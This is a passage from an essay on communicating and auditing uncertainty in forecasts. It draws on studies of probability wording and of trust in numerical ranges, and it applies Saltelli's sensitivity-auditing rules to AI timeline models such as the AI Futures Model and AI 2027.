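Readers can misread a probability phrase even when it has an official definition. David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the phrases conveyed. The answers often fell outside the official ranges and tended to be closer to 50% than the IPCC meant. Teigen reports similarly large gaps in tests of other scales. One health authority proposed calling any medical risk above 1% "high", but students and even doctors take a high risk to mean about 40% to 50%. Several researchers recommend printing the number beside the phrase, as in "likely (more than 66%)".

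Two phrases for the same probability can also lead to different decisions. Teigen and a colleague described a migraine patient who was considering a controversial treatment. Nearly everyone advised her to try it when told there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only a third did when told this was "quite uncertain", although people took both phrases to mean a chance of about 30% to 35%. The wording of a quality label could have a similar effect. "Partly supported by data" and "not fully supported by data" could describe the same input, and a forecaster who grades his own work will probably prefer the first.

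Readers can also think that a label grading the evidence describes the size of an effect. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans", because it considers the evidence that each causes cancer equally convincing. Many people took this to mean they were equally dangerous. In an AI scenario, "high confidence" next to a forecast of slow progress could similarly lead a reader to expect fast progress.

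Many people misread a numerical range as meaning that every value inside it is equally likely. Forecasters have trouble with ranges too. When researchers asked software developers how long tasks would take, the developers gave equally wide ranges whether they were supposed to be 50%, 75% or 90% sure that the range contained the actual time. An 80% range based on judgement may therefore be little wider than the same person's 50% range.

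### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Scientists and officials often fear that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Some participants read a plain figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a numerical range or read that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

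Across the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced it. The sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.21. The team then tested the range on the live BBC News website, where some readers of an article saw that unemployment was 3.9% and others also saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Among the 1,531 people who answered questions afterwards, those who had seen the range thought the figure less certain but trusted it and the statisticians just as much.

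*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Everyone read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and did not significantly affect trust in its source. Adding a sentence that said the number was uncertain, without saying by how much, lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and in its source by 0.12.

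Kerr and colleagues' second study is closer to AI forecasting because it included a projection. Some of its 2,309 British participants read that about 591 people a day would die of COVID-19 in the coming week, and some of those participants also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. The range did not significantly reduce trust in the number or its source, but the vague sentence again reduced trust in the number.

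AI forecasters therefore have little reason to hide their ranges. But trust stays in proportion only if people also trust a number less when its range is wider, and they may not. In one of the 2020 experiments, some people saw a range half as wide as the original and others saw one twice as wide. The width made no significant difference to how uncertain they thought the number was, though the result was close to significance. People may need something to compare a range with before they can tell that it is wide.

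This is a problem for forecasters who express poor evidence by widening the range. In medicine, some statisticians ask experts how much a study's flaws might have biased its results, and widen the error bars to match. Lifland did something similar informally. His time-horizon method gave a range that ended in 2039, but after allowing for things outside the model, he extended it beyond 2050. A careful reader can learn a lot from that difference, but if the 2020 experiment is a guide, casual readers may notice only that both forecasts have a range.

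Kerr and colleagues advise communicators to give a numerical range instead of saying vaguely that a figure is uncertain. This is good advice for official statistics, whose ranges usually come from data. But when a forecaster has guessed both the number and the range, giving the range could preserve more trust than the evidence justifies. A plain statement such as "we guessed this" may then be more useful because it lowers trust more. These experiments tested statements of uncertainty about the number, not labels for the evidence behind it, so they can't show how much such a statement would lower trust, or whether that would be the right amount.

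### Matching precision to knowledge

Another way to keep trust in proportion is to make the number itself less exact. Budescu and Thomas Wallsten proposed that an estimate should be as precise as the uncertainty of the outcome allows, which they call the congruence principle. A bookmaker can quote exact odds on a roulette wheel, but someone guessing the result of an election ten years away should probably use a phrase like "fairly likely".

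People already apply the principle to subjects they know are unpredictable. Teigen reports that people trust weather forecasts less when they give a single temperature than when they give a range. But readers can apply it only if they know how predictable the subject is, and few people who come across an AI timeline can judge that.

Lifland and Jurkovic's main table follows the principle fairly well by rounding the forecasts to whole years. Their appendix gives the same result to the month, as August 2027. They also warn there that the effects of changes to the model are not precise to within a month or two, because each comes from only 5,000 random runs. That warning covers only the noise from the random draws. Inputs such as the 10% are also uncertain, so even a single year is more exact than the inputs justify.

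Vague wording is also a problem, because nobody can score the accuracy of a phrase like Aschenbrenner's "strikingly plausible". A forecaster can avoid both vagueness and false precision by giving a rounded probability for a definite event, such as a 30% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

### Grades are judgements too

Experts disagree about pedigree as well as about the numbers themselves. Van der Sluijs and colleagues had 19 experts grade the most important inputs to the energy model, and deliberately did not ask them to agree. Their charts show the lowest and highest score for each criterion, so readers can see where the experts differed. Averaging the experts' scores would have hidden this, and averaging across criteria hides even more. In the paint study, sales figures for two of the five sectors scored 0 for validation, meaning that nobody had checked them against anything,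 but their overall strength was still 0.7.

The strengths of 0.56, 0.13 and 0.19 in the AI 2027 example themselves break the congruence principle. Each turns four rough judgements into a figure with two decimal places, and a reader could easily take 0.56 for a measurement. A page of pedigree scores, even low ones, might also impress people as Eriksson's meaningless equation did. A single word beside each input, such as "measured", "calculated" or "guessed", would carry less information but would be harder to mistake for science.

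Who assigns the grades also matters. Forecasters know best where their numbers came from, but they have an interest in good grades. Few outsiders, who have less of an interest, have time to check the numbers, as the hunt for AI 2027's coding error showed. As a compromise, forecasters could publish their own grades with a one-sentence explanation for each, so that a critic can dispute a single grade without examining the whole model.

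Labels can also disappear before they reach the public. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons that helped make the case for war. An official inquiry later found that the confidential assessments had contained warnings about the limits of the intelligence, and that the dossier had not made them clear enough. The same can happen to an AI forecast without anyone intending it. A journalist who copies a date from a chart will leave behind any grade that is in a supplement, but is more likely to include the grade if it is on the same line of the chart as the date.

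AI forecasters have begun to use looser labels. Lifland and Jurkovic wrote that they had better data on time horizons and costs than on the other gaps, which they had estimated "much less rigorously". AI 2040's "Speculative Analysis" heading and the RAND review's ratings of signals as robust or weak are labels too. All of these apply to whole documents or groups of numbers, so a reader still can't tell which single input a forecast date depends on.

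Researchers could test finer labels cheaply by showing readers the same forecast of when a superhuman coder will arrive. Half the readers would see the forecast's most important input labelled "measured", and the other half would see it labelled "guessed". The researchers would tell them afterwards which label was true. If both groups believed the forecast equally, the label would not be working. If the "guessed" group believed it less, the researchers could add a third group that saw no label. If the third group believed the forecast as much as the "measured" group did, readers would be assuming that an unlabelled number is a good one.

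## What would an audit ask of a model behind an AI scenario?

Labels can show how well founded each input is, but a model's result also depends on how the inputs combine and which question the modellers chose. Sensitivity analysis, a standard statistical method, examines how the inputs combine. Sensitivity auditing is broader and also covers the modellers' assumptions, their choice of question and how people use the result.

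### Moving one input, or all of them

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input and leaves the others at their usual values. The test that started AI 2027's time horizon at 15 nanoseconds did this. The method is quick, but it can miss a risk entirely when the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

Suppose AI companies could automate coding with either larger models or better tools, and will succeed as soon as either one works. A forecaster expects each to take 3 years, but thinks either could take 8.

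| Years for larger models | Years for better tools | Years until coding is automatic |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 |

Someone who changes one input at a time never tests both delays together, and will conclude that neither matters. But if each approach independently has a 30% chance of taking 8 years, there is a 9% chance that both will, causing a five-year delay. If the same obstacle, such as a chip shortage, would hold up both, that chance could be as high as 30%.

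A global sensitivity analysis varies all of a model's inputs together. In the procedure that Saltelli (2016) outlines, the analyst picks one output, discusses with other people which inputs might matter, and gives each input a range. The analyst then repeatedly draws a value from every range and runs the model on each set of values. The results show how uncertain the output is and how much each input contributes to that uncertainty. AI forecasters who use Monte Carlo simulation have already done most of these runs.

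*What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) compares varying a model's inputs one at a time to testing a scaffold by shaking each of its stairs separately. The method gets worse as the number of inputs grows. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model has 33 parameters. Setting each one high and then low takes 66 runs, none of which changes more than one parameter, while there are about 8.6 billion ways to set all 33 either high or low.

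In that model, how far one parameter moves the forecast depends on the other settings. A user of the web tool reported that when the growth parameter Kwa objected to was set to 1, which makes growth purely exponential, the automation of coding moved to 2042. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the model, Kokotajlo made the same change with his own settings and got 2034, five years later than before. When he also used the faster recent doubling time of about four months, he got 2030.

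A commenter on the post found another interaction while trying to push the date back to about 2040. Raising the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs to the tool's highest setting was not enough. Combining that setting with a growth parameter of 0.95 gave July 2038.

Kwa's eight-parameter model at METR also has an interaction between parameters. He varied each parameter while drawing the others at random, which is better than holding them fixed. The two that delayed the date most were how quickly better software becomes harder to find and how slowly extra capability turns into automation. Even a high value for the first gave 2034. He concluded that a date after 2036 would require high values of both.

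### Seven rules and five principles

Even a global analysis covers only the uncertainties its modellers include. Saltelli and his colleagues give the example of Yucca Mountain, where the American government planned to bury nuclear waste. The safety model combined 286 smaller models, and the modellers assumed that water seeped through the rock at between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year. Then researchers found a form of chlorine from atmospheric bomb tests at the depth of the planned store. Water must have carried it down within decades, and the estimate rose to around 3 metres a year. The modellers had treated the rock as uniform when it was full of cracks, and testing more values from their original range would not have revealed the mistake.

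Saltelli and colleagues therefore proposed sensitivity auditing, in a paper that a journal published in 2013. Its title comes from a novel in which a priest tries to confuse a young man with Latin, and they think some people use mathematics in the same way. They give auditors seven rules, which in plain words are:

1. Check whether anyone is using the model to impress or confuse people.
2. Hunt for assumptions, including those the modellers have forgotten they made.
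3. Look for uncertainty that the modellers have played down to get a usable answer.
4. Find the assumptions that matter most before a critic does.
5. Make the model open enough for outsiders to repeat the work.
6. Ask whether the model answers the right question.
7. Analyse the main result with all the assumptions varying together.

They also want people from outside the field to take part, including those a decision affects. An expert may not notice that a model leaves out what matters most to someone else.

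In 2020 Saltelli and 21 co-authors published a shorter list in *Nature*, and he also wrote about it in *Five lessons to improve how models serve society*. In their view, modellers should test their assumptions, resist the hubris of adding detail for its own sake, and be open about how their interests and values frame the question. Modellers should also consider the consequences of publishing a number, which can create false confidence, and admit what they don't know. The last two go furthest beyond statistics, because following them may mean not giving a number.

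### What audits have changed

A Dutch audit examined an estimate of the harm from overhead power lines. Studies had found a statistical link between living near the lines and childhood leukaemia, and a ministry asked the national public health institute how many cases the lines would account for if they were the cause. The institute estimated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, in a country with about 110 cases a year. De Jong and colleagues identified 35 assumptions behind this estimate, some of which the institute's report had not stated. They reviewed and ranked the assumptions at a workshop with experts, including some from the institute.

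The most influential assumptions also had the weakest support. The top one was that the lines cause leukaemia at all, and if they don't, the right figure is zero. The workshop also found that the most troublesome assumptions were in risk figures the institute had taken from epidemiologists, so checking the institute's own arithmetic would have missed them. The audit made clear how much the institute's figure depended on things nobody knew, though it did not produce a new one.

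Other audits have been more damaging. Laes and colleagues listed 30 steps and assumptions in a calculation of what a large nuclear accident would cost. Many of the people they consulted rejected the model as a guide to policy because they found its assumptions implausible or contentious. Saltelli and a colleague re-examined Nicholas Stern's analysis of climate change. *Climate Models as Economic Guides*, an essay Saltelli co-wrote for *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports that the range of possible damage was too wide to show whether action was urgent once they had allowed for all the uncertainties. The essay makes the same criticism of William Nordhaus's case for waiting.

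That result is easy to misuse, as Pindyck's criticism was. In his essay, he argues that theory and observation give strong reasons to act on climate change, but he objects to using the cost models as proof.

### Does more detail make a model less certain?

Modellers often respond to criticism by adding what they left out. *Climate Models as Economic Guides* warns that this may increase the uncertainty. In its 2009 climate projections, which the essay examines, the British weather service acknowledged that adding missing processes, such as methane feedbacks, could have this effect.

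Suppose a result comes from multiplying n numbers, each of which could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent. The typical error in the result is then a factor of 2^√n, which is 4 for four numbers and 8 for nine.

This doesn't prove that the model with four numbers is better. If the other five factors affect the outcome, leaving them out implicitly fixes each at a single value, which narrows the range without reducing the modellers' ignorance. Added detail improves a forecast when there are good data on the new part. Without such data, it can still make the range reflect the uncertainty more accurately, but only if the modellers let the new inputs vary as widely as their ignorance requires.

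Until 2026, the AI Futures Model left out the time a company needs to retrain its AI with newly discovered methods. When the group added that step, the estimated probability of very fast progress after the automation of coding fell. Halstead suspected that there were more such delays nobody had thought of, so he manually set a six-month minimum, in a quarter of the simulated histories, for the stage from automated coding to AIs that match top experts.

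### The AI Futures Model, rule by rule

Full sensitivity audits of AI timelines models are hard to find, but the AI Futures Project has published enough about its own model for outsiders to begin one. Since August 2026, its web tool has used coding uplift by default to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, with the time horizon and company revenue as alternatives.

An auditor checking whether a model is being used as rhetoric would ask how its authors chose the inputs and what they do with the result. The AI Futures Project concedes that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards parameters that confirmed their views. They tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, but Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's results when he set his uplift parameters. In November, Lifland and colleagues used their new forecast to call for an industry-wide pause,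 ideally followed by an international agreement. The group stands to gain from an early date because it strengthens that case and attracts attention. This is a reason to check the work but not evidence of bias, and in December 2025 the group published a model that moved its dates years later. Epoch AI is more cautious about GATE, its economic model of automation. In the documentation, it recommends GATE for general patterns and warns that the exact figures are much less reliable.

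Users of the AI Futures tool can change the parameters and switch off some features, but they have less control over the model's structure. For example, the model assumes that AI improves with effective compute, not simply with time. A commenter on the December post guessed that anyone who had forecast computer chips this way in 1990 would have done worse than someone who extended a straight line over time. Another cited a 2013 study of 62 technologies, in which cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than time did. If investment slows, a forecast based on compute would slow too, while a straight line over time would not.

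Other assumptions are harder to see. The December model implied that training data improve in step with algorithms. Some assumptions came from METR's measurements, much as the Dutch institute's assumptions came from epidemiologists. Kokotajlo believes that the people METR timed on long tasks tended to be more skilled than those it timed on short ones. He also notes that METR's curve-fitting method can give an AI a shorter time horizon when it gets better at some tasks.

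The third rule is about uncertainty that modellers have played down. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave these dates for the Automated Coder, combining the model with their own judgement:

| Forecaster | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

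Saltelli and colleagues quote a test for such ranges from the economist Edward Leamer, who considers a conclusion sturdy only if the assumptions vary widely enough to be credible and the results still fall in a range narrow enough to be useful. Kokotajlo's range covers a little over three years and would be very useful if it were right. Lifland's covers 43 years, so it is easier to believe but harder to plan around. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%, but METR's October estimate then supported earlier dates.

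The group has done best at identifying the assumptions that most affect its results. It published a basic sensitivity analysis and made the five most influential parameters the main sliders on the website. In the post that launched the model, Kokotajlo reported how exponential growth would change his forecast date. By August the group preferred coding uplift, partly because the forecast depends much less on whether growth in uplift accelerates.

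Openness is harder with a model this large. Kwa builds such models himself, but when this one came out he could not find all the equations in one place and had a chatbot compile them. He wrote in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that he felt he understood the model reasonably well after talking to two members of the team for about an hour, which few readers can do. Outsiders also can't check some of the evidence. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that private information pushed him towards earlier dates, and in August he drew on another researcher's private estimate of how much AI speeds up research.

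The group also chose what to forecast, which is how soon AI companies could reach milestones it defined itself. Until August it had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some authors assumed they did not. The forecasts now describe what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. That is a sensible question for someone deciding whether to call for a pause, but a school planning its courses needs a date that also allows for new laws and failed investments, and none of the model's sliders can convert the forecast into such a date.

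Coding uplift may be the wrong measure even for the group's own question. A reader of the August update asked how a speed-up could show when a company would do without its engineers. Under Kwa's formula, AIs that do 95% of the work make people 20 times as productive, because 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. In Kokotajlo's simple version, an Automated Coder arrives at that uplift. But if people still do an essential 5%, a company that laid them all off would produce nothing. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that AIs will eventually do every coding task. In the version Kwa examined, the curve for the share of tasks that AIs can do levelled off at 105%, so that it was sure to pass 100%, and he found the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary.

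The last rule requires all the assumptions to vary together. The simulation does this for the parameters, and the authors' weights combine its three dating methods into one forecast. Saltelli and colleagues recommend this kind of combination over analysing each scenario separately. The main thing that doesn't vary is the structure all the runs share, such as the division of research into coding and "taste". Kwa's model has no such division, so comparing the two models partly tests it.

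### Who would do the auditing?

A workshop like the Dutch one takes time, and AI forecasts change quickly. The AI Futures Project replaced its August forecast within three months. It published the November one in a hurry because it considered the subject urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. A year-long audit would examine a forecast that nobody was using any more. But the milestone definitions and much of the model's structure stay the same between versions, so auditors could start with those and leave the latest parameter values until last.

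Nobody has the job of auditing the models behind AI scenarios. American government agencies have had guidance since 2002 on letting outsiders reproduce their results, but no such rule applies to a group that publishes a forecast on its own website. Saltelli and colleagues observe that researchers have little reason to reproduce a model unless it is already controversial, as AI 2027 was.

People can also use audits to obstruct work they dislike. When the White House budget office proposed stricter rules for risk assessment in 2006, a critic said the aim was to bog regulation down in the name of transparency. An AI company that disliked a forecast could keep asking for more reviews. A limited audit would be harder to abuse. Forecasters could answer the seven questions on one page when they publish, and a funder could pay one outsider to dispute the answers. The page would take perhaps a day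 to write and would give critics a starting point.

### Forecasts without a model

People rarely ask such questions of a columnist who writes that AGI is decades away, or of an executive who says it is coming next year. Neither claims the authority of a simulation, which could justify the difference, but a government that does nothing because it trusts the columnist is also relying on a forecast that could be wrong.

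*Climate Models as Economic Guides* distinguishes between scholars using models to gain insight into their own subject and the same scholars or others using them to justify a policy. The second use needs much stronger evidence. The distinction also applies to forecasts made without models. This suggests a fairer standard, in which the amount of scrutiny would depend on what people want to do with a forecast and not on whether it has equations.

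A forecast based on judgement can pass much of an audit if its author gives numbers and reasons. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. She started from the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, and raised this to 24 because recent progress might be faster than the trend. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40. By March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. Her forecast used no simulation, but readers can still see that it was wrong and that she had relied too much on the long-run trend.

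Verbal scenarios need a different test, because a plot has no parameters to vary. Scenario writers could name the events that most affect the ending, give each a rough probability, and describe what would follow if two of them both went the other way. *AI 2027* does a little of this by including two endings that depend on one committee vote. Writers could also disclose what they gain if readers believe the story. For example, a fund manager who holds chip shares would gain financially.

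An audit can test sceptical forecasts too. Suppose someone says that no company will have an Automated Coder before 2040. In Kokotajlo's simple uplift model, the gain from AI has to double 4.2 times from August 2026 to reach that milestone. If this takes the 161 months to January 2040, the gain doubles every 38 months, whereas Kokotajlo estimated every five months. The sceptic can defend the slower rate, argue that current uplift is far below 2, or reject the method because the last few per cent of the work may be hard to automate. Each is a reasonable answer with a specific claim that other people can check.
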